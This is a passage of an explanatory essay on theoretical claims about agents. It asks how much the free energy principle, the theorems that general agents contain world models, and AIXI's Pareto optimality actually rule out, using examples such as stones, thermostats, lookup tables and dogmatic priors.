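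If the fluctuations have a convenient size, the long-run probabilities are easy to calculate. When the surface is 4 degrees warmer than average, the core is most likely 4 degrees warmer too, and the air is 2 degrees warmer on average. Once we know the surface temperature, the core tells us nothing more about the air, so the surface is a Markov blanket. We can therefore say that a core 4 degrees above average "believes" the air is about 2 degrees above average. If the surface is *b* degrees above average and the core *m* degrees, the free energy is

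*F* = ¼*b*² + ¾(*m* − *b*)² + a constant.

For any surface temperature, a stone's free energy is lowest when its core is equally warm. So when we put a cold stone in the sun, its core reduces this free energy by warming up.

In 2019, Friston set stones aside as "inert", meaning that we can ignore their internal states when we predict their motion. Ordinary mechanics is enough for inert systems, and his examples include pendulums and heavenly bodies. He allows that such a system shows a simple form of self-organization, appropriate for "a rock on the dark side of the moon". Setting stones aside is a sensible choice about where to use the theory, but it doesn't stop a stone from satisfying the definitions.

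### Inert, active and strange particles

The later paper *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) draws the distinctions more precisely. It calls any thing with a blanket a particle and classifies particles by which of their states influence which others. An inert particle has no active states, so nothing inside it affects its boundary. Nobody could observe whether such a particle infers anything, and the paper concludes that the free energy principle doesn't support panpsychism, the view that mind is everywhere.

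However, a stone isn't inert in this sense, because a warm core heats the surface. Suppose we divide the surface into two thin layers. The outer layer exchanges heat with the air and the inner layer but not with the core, so it counts as sensory. The inner layer exchanges heat with the outer layer and the core but not with the air, so it counts as active, which makes the stone an active particle.

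A stone may also be a conservative particle, which is an active particle with negligible random fluctuations. Friston and colleagues say that arguably all large particles are conservative. They also require the history of the internal states to encode a belief about the history of the external ones. A stone without fluctuations meets this requirement because we can use the core's temperature history to work out the second layer's, then the outer layer's, and then the air's.

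The remaining category does exclude the stone. In a strange particle, active states don't directly influence internal states, so the particle's own actions can affect its internal states only through its senses. Friston and colleagues give the example of a fish that swims after food. To an observer the fish is hunting, but in their description it believes that the water happens to carry it to its meals. A stone can't be strange however we label its layers, because heat flows both ways between neighbors, so any layer that the core warms can also warm the core.

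An ordinary thermostat has the causal structure of a strange particle. The room affects the sensor, the sensor affects the controller, the controller affects the heater, and the heater affects the room. Each influence runs in one direction only, so the heater doesn't act directly on the controller. Thermostats and fish therefore both count as strange particles, while stones don't. Friston and colleagues accept that the behavior they call sentient can be so simple that it is trivial, and they give a thermostat as the example.

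### What the principle rules out

The one-bit thermostat discussed earlier has four possible policies. A normal thermostat keeps the room near its target. A reversed one heats a warm room until it is as hot as the heater can make it, and leaves a cold room cold. The third policy is to always heat, and the fourth is to never heat. Given some fluctuations, each policy produces its own long-run distribution of temperatures, and we calculate surprisal from that distribution. For the reversed thermostat, extreme temperatures are normal and 20 degrees is surprising. All four policies therefore minimize surprisal as the principle defines it, and the claim excludes none of them.

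This resembles Shah's utility function for a rock, which also takes its numbers from whatever the system does. Friston and colleagues draw a related parallel with the complete class theorem in statistics. On their reading, for any behavior and any preferences, some prior beliefs make the behavior optimal. If someone who hates getting wet leaves their umbrella at home in a downpour, we can say they believe it is dry outside.

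The premises rule out more than the conclusion does. A perfect Markov blanket requires that nothing outside influence the inside directly, but *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (2021) points out that X-rays and gravity bypass the boundary. The Moon pulls on a fish's brain as well as its skin. Taken strictly, the premise fails for both fish and stones. We can ignore such small influences, but then we have to say how large an influence the blanket can tolerate. Otherwise the claim about everything that persists has no definite scope.

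### Gaps in the proof

Some critics doubted that the theorem was correct. In *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020) examined the version that Friston published in 2013. They noticed that he and his colleagues had used two definitions of a Markov blanket. Under the first, the inside and outside don't affect each other directly. Under the second, they are statistically independent given the blanket's present state.

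Having no direct influence on each other is easy to confuse with being independent given the present state of whatever lies between. Suppose Ann and Bob communicate only through a forgetful messenger, so neither influences the other directly. Both may remember yesterday's message after the messenger has forgotten it. What Ann knows is then still evidence of what Bob knows, even if we know everything about the messenger's present state. Biehl and colleagues constructed systems of four variables showing that either condition can hold without the other.

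They then proved that the 2013 theorem can fail even when both conditions hold. When the theorem does hold, the belief can still be arbitrarily wrong. For example, we can assign the core of the layered stone the permanent belief that the air is 50 degrees hotter than usual. The mismatch then depends only on the outer layer, so it doesn't affect how the free energy changes with the second layer or the core. The equations therefore still hold, even though the core has inferred nothing.

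In the 2019 version, a belief belongs to the most likely internal state for a given blanket state, rather than to the actual internal state. Biehl and colleagues treat this as a different proposal, which their counterexamples don't refute. But they question whether the inside then encodes the belief, because the blanket alone determines the most likely internal state. For instance, once someone has measured the stone's surface, measuring its core tells them nothing more about the air temperature.

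Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020), in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, replied that some of these observations "are correct and none confound" the principle. In their view, it applies only to blankets that arise from sparse coupling, where no state is influenced by all the others. They conceded that early formulations hadn't made this explicit, and that the 2019 monograph contains at least one technical error. They regarded the mismatch as the difference between exact and approximate inference. The added condition answers the counterexamples about blankets but narrows the theorem. Calling the mismatch approximate inference means little if the approximation can be wrong by any amount.

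Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2022), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, studied simple linear systems with random fluctuations and found that the principle's conditions hold only for a narrow range of parameters. Systems that meet these conditions lack the asymmetries between perception and action that are usual in living things. A central step in the argument for the principle also treats the average of a system's changes as if it were the change in its average state, which isn't generally valid even for linear systems. Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, accepted these results but denied that they undermine the principle.

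Newer versions avoid some of these problems by using whole histories instead of present states. *On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022) and Friston and colleagues both formulate the principle for histories without assuming a steady state. If Ann and Bob communicate only through a messenger, and we know everything the messenger has ever heard and said, we can learn nothing more about what Bob knows from what Ann knows. For histories, the absence of direct influence is enough for a Markov blanket, provided the fluctuations are independent.

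This improves the mathematics, but it admits more systems, so this premise rules out less than before. The new version also requires that different histories of the blanket lead to different most likely histories inside it. Friston and colleagues cite a precise condition for linear systems and expect many nonlinear ones to qualify, but do not prove which ones do.

### A principle and a process model

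Many defenders reply that critics are testing the wrong thing. *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*, a critical essay, says that the principle is widely accepted to be an unfalsifiable tautology, including by Friston himself. Experiments can instead refute a process model, which describes how a particular system carries out the supposed inference. One such model is predictive coding, in which higher areas of the brain send predictions to lower areas and receive the errors in return. Recordings from neurons could contradict this model without refuting the principle, because some other process might fit.

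In *The math is not the territory*, the philosopher Mel Andrews (2021) separates a model's structure, which is its mathematics, from its construal, which is what scientists take the mathematics to describe. Andrews argues that the free energy principle is only a structure, so demanding that it be falsifiable is a category mistake, and both the praise and the criticism of it are largely mistaken. Van Es (2020) similarly argues in *Living models or life modelled?* that the models are scientists' instruments.

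Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues argued in 2022 that much of the literature confuses two uses of the term "Markov blanket". Statisticians use a Markov blanket to simplify calculations in a model, and it needn't correspond to any physical boundary. Friston's followers often treat it as a real boundary between an organism and its surroundings. The statistical mathematics can't establish that such a boundary exists, since a modeler who chose different variables might find different blankets.

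In *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy* (2022, revised 2025), Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston reject the charge that they mistake the map for the territory. They see the free energy principle as a way of modeling systems that can themselves be described as modeling their surroundings. *A framework for the use of generative modelling in non-equilibrium statistical mechanics* (2024) adds that the same charge is a general criticism of scientific modeling.

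Friston's language has become more cautious. The 2022 paper calls the principle a method for describing behavior, and says only that it "looks as if" the inside of a particle infers the outside, because the blanket hides the inside. *Design, Cups, and Blankets* (2026) similarly says that if a system keeps its structure, we can model it as if it minimized free energy. *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026) discusses the continuing dispute over how general and how falsifiable the principle is.

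Andrews's defense seems right, but it limits what the principle can support. If the principle is only a structure, nobody can cite it as evidence that brains make inferences, or that stones do. Newtonian mechanics has the same limitation until we specify the forces.

### Filling in the model

Here the counterpart of a force law is a generative model, which gives the probabilities of the possible causes and of the inputs each cause would produce. Suppose an animal's model is that the temperature is usually 20 degrees, give or take 1 degree, and that its senses are off by about 1 degree. If it senses 24 degrees, minimizing free energy leads to an estimate of 22. Any other estimate would contradict the claim that the animal minimizes free energy, provided we fixed the model in advance. If we could choose the model after learning the animal's estimate, we could fit any number.

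Friston, Da Costa and Parr write that the principle by itself is "just a theoretical exercise", and that it gets more interesting when researchers write down a generative model and simulate it. Such a model can specify what a system aims for as well as what it perceives. A model in which the room should stay near 20 degrees excludes the other three thermostat policies. We need to know what the device is for to write this model, as we did when we fixed the thermostat's utility function at the start.

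Another addition is planning. A planner compares possible courses of action by their expected free energy, which Friston and colleagues define as

expected cost − expected information gain.

Inputs that are familiar to a system, or that it prefers, have low surprisal. Suppose a mouse knows that food is behind one of two doors, each equally likely. It can look through a window that shows which door, or it can wait. If the inputs from both options have the same surprisal, looking has the lower expected free energy by 1 bit, because the mouse learns where the food is. The claim then rules out a mouse that waits. But if we may choose the surprisal of the inputs from looking after we watch the mouse, we can set it 2 bits higher, and then waiting has the lower expected free energy.

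Once the cost function is fixed, a model of planning yields testable predictions. In one simulation by Friston and colleagues, a program has to work out whether a face is upright, inverted or rotated. It directs its gaze to the places it expects to be most informative and tends not to return immediately to a place it has just examined. An experimenter could compare this pattern with people's eye movements.

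We also have to specify how far ahead a system must plan. Friston and colleagues leave this deliberately vague, so that a particle with a very short horizon, which only reacts, can qualify. If we require the system to accept a worse outcome now to get information it will use several steps later, a thermostat no longer qualifies.

The table applies each assumption separately to four systems. The random policy switches a heater on and off by coin toss, and the lookup table stores the responses of a planner that controls the same heater.

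| Added assumption | Stone | Normal thermostat | Random policy | Lookup table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No direct influence between inside and outside | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Strange wiring, with negligible fluctuations | fail | pass | fail | pass |
| Generative model with the room near 20 degrees | fail | pass | fail | pass |
| Planning several steps ahead, with fixed costs | fail | fail | fail | pass |

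To exclude the lookup table as well, we would have to look inside the system and check that it actually calculates expected free energy.

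## The claim that capable behavior requires a world model inside

If a robot can find its way around any building, it presumably has some kind of map. Some AI researchers claim more generally that any sufficiently capable system contains a world model, meaning something that predicts how the system's surroundings will respond to its actions.

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a possible counterexample to such claims. Programmers list every typed conversation of up to an hour in which one side's replies are all sensible, and store the list in a machine. Each time someone types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and types the next line. It converses as well as a person, but it only looks up lines and copies them. Block concluded that the machine has the intelligence of a toaster, and that whether behavior is intelligent depends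 partly on how the system produces it.

Block's machine is a lookup table that can hold a conversation. Some claim that anything that converses as well as this machine contains a working model of the world. This claim has content because it rules out such a table. But the table is possible in principle, so the claim is false as it stands. Its defenders can either add an assumption that excludes the table, such as a limit on size, or weaken "contains a world model" until it is true of the table too.

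### How big the table would be

Suppose a robot receives 8 bits from its sensors at each step and runs for 100 steps. With 256 possible readings per step, there are 256¹⁰⁰ = 2⁸⁰⁰ possible series of readings, or about 6.7 × 10²⁴⁰. A complete table needs an entry for each, plus entries for the shorter series that lead up to them. The number of entries would exceed the number of atoms in the observable universe, roughly 10⁸⁰, starting at step 34.

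This argument works only if the system could face any of those histories. A lookup table that passes a fixed exam of 1,000 questions needs just 1,000 entries, so a high score on a known exam doesn't rule out that the system is a lookup table.

Whether a limit excludes a table that copies a compact agent also depends on what is limited. A limit on description length, meaning the length of the shortest program that produces the behavior, doesn't exclude the table, because a program that runs the agent on every possible history and stores the replies is hardly longer than the agent's own program. A limit on the time per reply doesn't exclude it either, because the machine can find an entry by following one branch for each reading. A limit on memory does exclude the table, and so does a limit on total computing time if it includes the time spent filling in the table.

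Unlike the table, a program that tries every possible plan before each move needs little memory. But with only two actions and 100 steps, it has to try 2¹⁰⁰ plans, or about 10³⁰.

| Limit on | Table that copies a compact agent | Program that tries every plan |
|---|---|---|
| Description length | allowed | allowed |
| Memory | excluded | allowed |
| Time per reply | allowed | excluded |
| Total time, including filling in the table | excluded | excluded |

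These assumptions are mild, since every real system has limited memory and time. But they don't imply that the system contains a world model. A table of the sums of all pairs of ten-digit numbers would need about 10²⁰ entries, so a pocket calculator must instead use some regularity in arithmetic. It could add column by column in decimal or convert the numbers to binary first, and we can't tell which from the size limit. Similarly, a robot that copes with 100 steps of unfamiliar readings must exploit regularities in its surroundings, but it might do so without any separate part that we would call a model.

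### Does agent-like behavior imply agent-like structure?

Researchers in agent foundations have looked for conditions that would close this gap. Scott Garrabrant raised the question in 2019. *Agent structure problem* describes the resulting idea as a "pre-formal conjecture" that a system with agent-like behavior probably has agent-like structure.

Garrabrant didn't accept a giant lookup table as a direct counterexample, because perhaps only something with an agent's architecture could produce one. In his longer version of the conjecture, the architecture must exist in the program, in its causal history, or in the process that brought the program to our attention. Block's machine satisfies this version, since people wrote its replies. But this version no longer claims that the architecture is inside the system. And if people have an agent's architecture, anything a person notices, including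 a rock, satisfies the last alternative. To avoid this, we would have to require that the process was searching for the behavior.

In 2022, John Wentworth conjectured that a system very likely contains a world model and a search process if it robustly steers distant parts of the world into a small set of states. The conjectured probability approaches 1 as the system gets larger or better at steering. The search process, as he defines it, is a fairly self-contained part that takes in a description of a problem and returns a plan. The world model is another such part, which the search process can consult. Wentworth doesn't count proofs that a system merely behaves as if it had these parts, which excludes the coherence and good regulator theorems.

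A result like this would be a selection theorem, which states that agents selected by a certain criterion have a certain property (*Summary of robust agents learn causal world model*).

People who discussed Wentworth's version suggested several counterexamples, including a nuclear bomb, which reliably transforms everything around it without any model or plan. One reply was that the bomb leaves its surroundings in one of a vast number of disordered states, rather than one of a small set. Another was that the bomb works by brute force and does the same thing wherever it is, so the conjecture should require actions that suit the starting situation.

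The participant who suggested the bomb also imagined a computer that waits 24 hours and then takes over other computers through a flaw in their software. It has no model of the world, though its programmer does. Its success isn't robust either, because it ends as soon as someone fixes the flaw. One participant suggested the conjecture should be about something like a thermostat that keeps a room warm even while a hostile civilization tries to cool it.

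Natural selection is harder to dismiss. It fits organisms to very different surroundings and keeps doing so when those surroundings change. One participant suggested that we could call DNA its model and individuals' choices of mates its very short-sighted planning, but doubted that these were the right concepts. Another compared natural selection to a factory that copies whichever of yesterday's robots did best. If the factory also trains a program to predict how new designs will perform, then searches for designs with good predictions, it has an obvious model and search process, which it acquired to improve faster. This suggests that a limit on time might matter more than a limit on size.

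Even an efficient program may not keep its model in one place. A participant described a program that starts with a plan and repeatedly adjusts it to do better on sampled guesses about the world. It should end up with the same plan as a program that first settles on a model and then searches for a plan. But it never stores a best guess about the world, so inspecting its memory would not reveal one. The participant thought it would be very interesting to prove that the most efficient programs do keep modeling and planning apart.

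Wentworth set a higher bar for disproofs than for proofs. A proof may use any mathematical framework that plausibly applies to the real world, whereas a disproof has to work for all of them. He would not be surprised if a counterexample showed that the problem statement had left something out. This is a reasonable way to run a research project, but as Popper would have pointed out, a conjecture that can gain a new condition after every counterexample doesn't yet rule out anything definite.

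Alex Altair led a team of six that worked on the problem in early 2024. In *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, he restates it as finding conditions under which agent-like behavior implies agent-like structure, and says these conditions should correspond to something that occurs naturally. He defines a system's behavior as agent-like if its presence makes the world go differently than it would by default, and the more specific the target, the more agent-like the behavior. A boulder in a stream also changes where the water goes, so a theorem would need something like Wentworth's robustness as well. The team ran out of time before finding a theorem to prove, and the idea remains a conjecture.

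The reverse inference fails too. *Unsuccessful agents* gives the example of an agent that may have an excellent planner but can't achieve anything because it has no input or output.

### What a robust doctor must know

Two theorems by researchers at Google DeepMind are much more definite. They concern what we can work out from a system's decisions and don't require any particular parts inside it.

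*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) is about agents that still decide well after their surroundings change. Suppose a doctor has to guess whether each patient in a ward is infected, 80% of them are, and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. The doctor then hears that a randomly chosen fraction of all the patients has received a perfect cure. If the fraction is 20%, 64% of patients are still infected, so "infected" is still the better guess. The better guess changes at 37.5%, because half the patients are then infected (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5). So if a doctor who always makes the best guess switches at 37.5%, we can work out that 80% of the patients were infected to begin with.

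Other changes reveal what causes what. Infections cause fevers, so the doctor normally takes a patient's temperature into account. Suppose every patient has taken a drug that brings down fevers but doesn't cure infections. A good doctor will stop treating a normal temperature as evidence against infection. If fevers caused infections instead, the drug would prevent infections, and a good doctor would diagnose fewer of them.

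Richens and Everitt prove that the best decisions under all changes of this kind are almost always enough to reconstruct a causal model of everything that affects the outcome. Such a model specifies which variables influence which, and with what probabilities. If the decisions are slightly worse than the best, the errors in the model grow in proportion to the loss, and some weak influences may be missing. Conversely, they prove that anyone with the causal model can work out good decisions.

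The theorem's assumptions are demanding. The agent has to cope with changes to every variable in its environment, although it may know which change has occurred. The theorem also covers only decisions that don't affect the environment, such as diagnoses, so it doesn't apply to a thermostat, which heats the room it measures. Richens and Everitt expect that someone could remove this restriction.

### Reading probabilities from a robot's choices

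*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) deals with agents that do act on their environment. It assumes that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, that every state can be reached from every other, and that the probability of moving from one state to another under a given action never changes. It also assumes that the agent sees the current state and doesn't choose its actions at random.

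We give this agent goals made of steps, such as "eventually reach the kitchen, then immediately turn on the dishwasher". A goal can offer alternatives, joined by "or", and its depth is the number of steps in the longest alternative. For every goal of depth at most *n*, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If the best policy succeeds 80% of the time and δ is 0.25, the agent must succeed at least 60% of the time.

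Suppose a robot pushes a sticking door, which opens on 70% of pushes, and we want to discover this figure from the robot's choices alone. We give it a goal with two alternatives:

- beep, and then push the shut door ten times, with at most *k* of the pushes opening it; or
- flash a light, and then push the shut door ten times, with more than *k* of the pushes opening it.

The robot shuts the door again after each success. It can't affect how many pushes succeed, so it can only pick the likelier alternative, and its first action shows which one it picked.

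| *k* | Chance of at most *k* openings | Chance of more than *k* openings | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | flash |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | flash |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | beep |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | beep |

As we raise *k*, an optimal robot switches from flashing to beeping at *k* = 7, so we estimate that the door opens on 70% of pushes. If δ is 0.5, the robot may pick either alternative as long as it is at least half as likely as the other. It could then switch at 6, 7 or 8, and our estimate could be 60%, 70% or 80%.

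By repeating this for every state, action and next state, we get a full list of transition probabilities, which is what Richens and colleagues mean by a world model. If *p* is the true probability, the error in each estimate is at most

√(2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

The goal with ten pushes has a depth of 21, one step for the signal and two for each push. For the door and an optimal robot, the formula guarantees an error of at most about 0.14. To guarantee an error of at most 0.01, we need a depth of about 4,200, or 2,100 pushes. If δ is 0.9, we need ten times that depth. The agent needn't know much about rare events, because at a depth of 21 the formula allows an error of about 0.03 for an event with a probability of 0.01.

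The exclusion check shows that optimality rules out most behavior here. With *k* from 0 to 10, there are 2¹¹ = 2,048 possible patterns of beeps and flashes. Whatever the door is like, an optimal robot can produce only 11 of them, because it must flash up to some point and beep from then on. We can work out how often the door opens from where the robot switches. A constant function could count as a model in Conant and Ashby's theorem, but here a constant response is optimal only if the door hardly ever opens.

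The theorem does not apply to agents that pursue only immediate goals. Suppose the robot must get the door open with its next action, and can either push it or kick it. To choose optimally, it needs to know only which works more often. If both work equally often, either choice is optimal, whether they work 1% of the time or 99%. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of such an agent never put any limit on the transition probabilities.

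They tested a simplified procedure on agents that had learned from records of random movement in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. For agents trained on 10,000 steps, the average error fell from 0.066 with goals of depth 10 to 0.031 with goals of depth 200. For agents trained on only 500 steps, it fell from 0.171 to 0.155. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, yet the average error shrank with depth at about the rate the theorem leads us to expect.

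However, these agents were built to plan with an explicit world model. The procedure used only their choices, so the experiment shows that the procedure can recover a model we already know is there. The experiment isn't evidence that agents trained without a model acquire one. The agents that learned from 500 steps presumably had poor models, and testing them on longer goals couldn't fix that.

### A table that meets the conditions

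A lookup table can satisfy this theorem's conditions as well as any agent. We fill it with the action an optimal agent would take for every goal and history. For the door, its entries for the first action are "flash" for *k* from 0 to 6 and "beep" for *k* from 7 to 10. The procedure recovers the 70% from these entries just as it did from the robot, although the table never predicts a push or compares two plans.

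The theorem concerns the information in a policy and leaves open how the system computes its actions. Richens and colleagues write that they have proved that the policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses it, for instance to plan. The version in the conference proceedings is titled *General agents need world models*. "Contain", the verb in the other title, fits the theorem better, because "need" suggests that the agent uses the model.

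The weaker claim still has content. If we filled in the table's first actions for the door by tossing a coin for each, we would have 1 chance in 2,048 of getting them all right. In practice, getting them right requires finding out about the door first, but the programmer could do that instead of the system.

A size limit does not exclude the table here. No table could cover every possible goal, since even with only two possible steps there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sequences of ten steps, and about 10³⁰⁸ ways to join some of them with "or". But the proof uses only a few goals for each transition. In an environment like the one in the experiment, where each action in each state had at most 5 possible outcomes, there are at most 500 transitions. Storing eleven first actions for each takes 5,500 entries. Another 400 entries, one for each pair of current and target states, are enough to get the device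 back to where it has to repeat the action. A table with these 5,900 entries fits easily on a cheap chip and, without planning, can meet every goal that the proof needs for ten repetitions.

### An agent that wanders about

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that act partly by chance. A robot that tosses a coin to choose between beeping and flashing, then pushes the door as required, always has at least half the best possible chance of success. We can learn nothing about the door from its choices, so Cifuentes requires δ to be less than 1/2 for agents that act partly by chance.

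Cifuentes also proves that goals with only two simple alternatives are enough. For example, the robot can choose between opening the door several times in a row and failing once. With the 70% door, the probability is 34% for three openings in a row, 24% for four, and 30% for one failure. An optimal robot therefore prefers three openings to one failure, but one failure to four openings. From these two choices alone, we can work out that the door opens on between 68% and 72% of pushes.

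Another extension covers agents that can't see the whole state, and it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. The goals have no deadline, so after the first action the robot can move at random and will eventually have pushed the shut door ten times. Those pushes are as likely to succeed as any other agent's, so the robot is optimal for these goals even though it doesn't know where it is or whether it has finished. Cifuentes points out that only the first action requires any knowledge, and that the result might fail if slow agents were penalized. It also doesn't hold in general if the goals concern what the agent observes instead of the hidden states.

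This is a serious limit on the usual reading. The goals the proof relies on only require the agent to make one well-informed bet and then be patient, whereas most people would expect a "general agent" to plan routes and recover from mistakes.

An agent with a single fixed goal also reveals some information about its environment. *How much information does an optimal policy contain about its environment?* presents a result that holds for every non-constant reward function. A symmetry argument suggests how much information to expect. Suppose we start with no idea which action does what in any state, so that every deterministic policy is equally likely to be the best. With 20 states and 5 actions there are 5²⁰ such policies, so learning which one is best gives us 20 × log₂ 5, or about 46 bits. That is far too little to determine 500 probabilities.

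### From information to structure

Some later work draws stronger conclusions. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) cites the theorem as proof that general-purpose agents need world models. It argues that world modeling is a missing piece in research on language-model agents, and presents a model that simulates the environments in which they work. Such a simulator may well be useful, but the theorem gives no reason to add one, because if every sufficiently capable agent encodes a world model, so does one whose developers never gave it a separate model. Richens and colleagues think their result removes a key motivation for training agents without an explicit model, since the agent has to learn one anyway, but the result doesn't show which kind of training produces a capable agent faster.

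The term "world model" is also ambiguous. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), people use it for video generators and learned simulators as well as for models that predict the effects of actions. The theorem supplies only a list of probabilities for states that somebody has already defined. Because the goals refer to facts about those states, such as whether a door is open, an observer can't relabel the states freely afterwards.

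To find out whether a system uses a world model, researchers have to look inside it. Richens and Everitt describe a study of a language model that had learned to predict legal moves in Othello. The researchers found a representation of the board inside the language model. When they changed that representation, the predicted moves changed to match the new board, even for boards unlike any in the training data. The representation covers the current board but not what will happen next, so it is only part of a world model. Still, it is evidence about how the system works, and no lookup table would behave this way, because changing one entry in a table changes the reply to only one history.

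## The claim that the ideal learning agent AIXI is optimal

Some theorists study how well an imaginary agent could possibly do if it had every computable world model at once. Marcus Hutter proposed such an agent, AIXI, in 2000. At each step it takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. An environment is a program that gives the probabilities of the next observation and reward, given everything that has happened so far.

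AIXI, which no computer can run exactly, starts by giving simpler environments more weight. An environment whose shortest program has *n* bits gets a weight of about 2⁻ⁿ, the chance of spelling out that program with *n* coin tosses. AIXI then shifts weight toward the environments that best predicted its observations, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward, counting later rewards less.

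Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This seems like a merit, because a policy that isn't Pareto optimal could be replaced by one that earns more reward in some environment and no less in any other. The definition also doesn't require us to say how likely each environment is. *Quantum AIXI* (2025) and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still list Pareto optimality among AIXI's properties.

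### Every policy is Pareto optimal

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) prove by contradiction that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments.

1. Suppose some policy isn't Pareto optimal. Then a rival does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one.
2. The two policies must differ somewhere, so we can find a history that both could produce and after which they first act differently.
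3. We build an environment that plays back the observations and rewards of that history. If the next action is the original policy's, it then gives a reward of 1 forever, and otherwise 0 forever.
4. The original policy does better than the rival in this environment, which contradicts step 1.

The new environment is computable even if neither policy is, because its program stores only one finite history and one action.

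Suppose the original policy is to lie still forever, as a rock does, and the rival policy is to lie still for two steps and then move. In the environment we build, lying still on the third step earns a reward of 1 on that step and every later one, while moving earns 0 from then on. If each step's reward counts for 90% of the previous one's, the rewards from the third step onward make up 0.9² = 81% of the total. The rock beats its rival by 0.81, on a scale where 1 is the most any policy could get.

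*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) extended the proof to policies that choose actions at random. Suppose a random policy moves with probability 0.5 on the first step and a rival moves with probability 0.8. In an environment that gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent stays on that step and 0 forever if it moves, the random policy's expected reward per step is 0.5 and the rival's is 0.2.

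So Pareto optimality excludes no policy, and we can restore its content only by ruling out environments. Even two environments may be too many for the one-bit thermostat. Suppose cold and warm occasions are equally common, and the heater might be wired normally or in reverse. The normal and reversed policies are each always right under the matching wiring and always wrong under the other. "Always heat" and "always off" are right half the time under both. No policy does at least as well as another under both wirings and better under one, so all four are Pareto optimal. If we know that the wiring is normal, only the normal policy is Pareto optimal, but then the thermostat has little left to learn.

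### How a rock can outscore AIXI

Another criterion, balanced Pareto optimality, compares weighted averages over all environments. It is the same as having the highest Legg–Hutter intelligence, a score that Shane Legg and Hutter proposed in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) to measure "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The score of a policy π is

Υ(π) = Σ (weight of the environment) × (value of π in that environment),

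where the value is the expected total reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. AIXI gets the highest possible score, because it maximizes this same sum.

With fixed weights, the claim that a policy has the highest score rules out a great deal. But a policy can come close to that score without being intelligent. If each reward again counts for 90% as much as the previous one, the rewards after the first 44 steps make up less than 1% of the total. A lookup table that stores AIXI's actions for those 44 steps therefore scores within 0.01 of AIXI.

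The weights also depend on the language in which we write the programs. The programs run on a universal Turing machine, and there are infinitely many to choose from. Switching machines only renames the programs, but this changes their lengths and therefore their weights.

Suppose AIXI's first action in the old language is to move. We design a new language in which the machine first reads ten bits. If all ten are 1, it runs the rest as a program in the old language. Otherwise it runs one fixed environment, in which lying still on the first step brings a reward of 1 forever and moving brings 0 forever. The new language can express everything the old one could, with programs only ten bits longer. But random bits now produce the fixed environment at least 1,023 times out of 1,024. A rock, which never moves, scores above 0.999 in this language, while the AIXI that uses the old language scores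 below 0.001.

Leike and Hutter prove the general result that for any computable policy, even doing nothing, some language puts its score as close as we like to the highest possible. They also prove that for AIXI built on any given language, another language puts its score near 0 while other policies score near 1.

Changing the language harms prediction much less than it harms AIXI. Hutter's agent is based on Ray Solomonoff's method, which predicts a sequence by weighting programs in the same way. If some program generates the sequence, the method makes a limited number of mistakes, and a new language raises that limit by only a constant. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) concludes that the choice matters only for short sequences. The choice matters more for an agent because it doesn't find out what would have happened if it had acted differently, whereas a predictor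 sees the next symbol whatever it guessed.

### A threat that AIXI never tests

Leike and Hutter use this difference to make AIXI follow any computable deterministic policy. They choose a language that gives most of the weight to one particular environment. This environment behaves just as AIXI would otherwise have expected as long as the agent follows the policy, but after a single deviation, every reward is 0 forever. They call the resulting weights a dogmatic prior.

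Suppose the policy is to lie still, and the threatening environment starts with 100 times the weight of everything else. While AIXI lies still, both hypotheses predict the same observations, so the ratio of their weights never changes. Moving has an expected value of at most 1/101, since it earns no reward if the threat is real and at most 1 otherwise. AIXI will therefore lie still as long as it expects to get more than 0.01 from it. It never discovers that the threat is empty, because only moving would reveal that.

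In another of their examples, an agent gets a reward for each bit it predicts correctly. A dogmatic prior can make AIXI follow a policy that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than guessing. The threat doesn't work on an AIXI that cares only about the next reward, and that agent succeeds at the task.

If the agent cares about only a fixed number of steps, then for any deterministic policy we can choose a language that makes it the only optimal one. So the claim that a system acts as AIXI would in some language rules out no deterministic behavior over those steps. This resembles Shah's construction for a rock, except that here we choose the beliefs, rather than the utility function, to fit the behavior.

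Some programming languages make every policy optimal. For an agent that lives for 20 steps and chooses between two actions at each, we can let the first 20 bits of each program specify which of the agent's actions to reverse. Every pattern of reversals has the same weight, so every series of actions has the same expected reward, and even choosing actions by coin toss is optimal.

Leike describes a purer case of relabeling. AIXItl, Hutter's computable version of AIXI, uses only programs that it can prove never overestimate their future reward. Leike changes the programming language so that every program runs as before, but the machine running it also searches for a contradiction in arithmetic and would output an impossibly high estimate if it found one. If arithmetic is consistent, this never happens, so every environment keeps its old weight. But arithmetic can't prove its own consistency,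 so AIXItl can't verify any program and has none to use.

### The search for a natural language

We could restore the content of the Legg–Hutter score by agreeing on a reference machine. Legg and Hutter admitted that changing the machine can change which of two agents counts as more intelligent, but said that the ranking of the simple agents they considered wasn't particularly sensitive to natural choices of machine. This is reassuring only if we can say which choices are natural.

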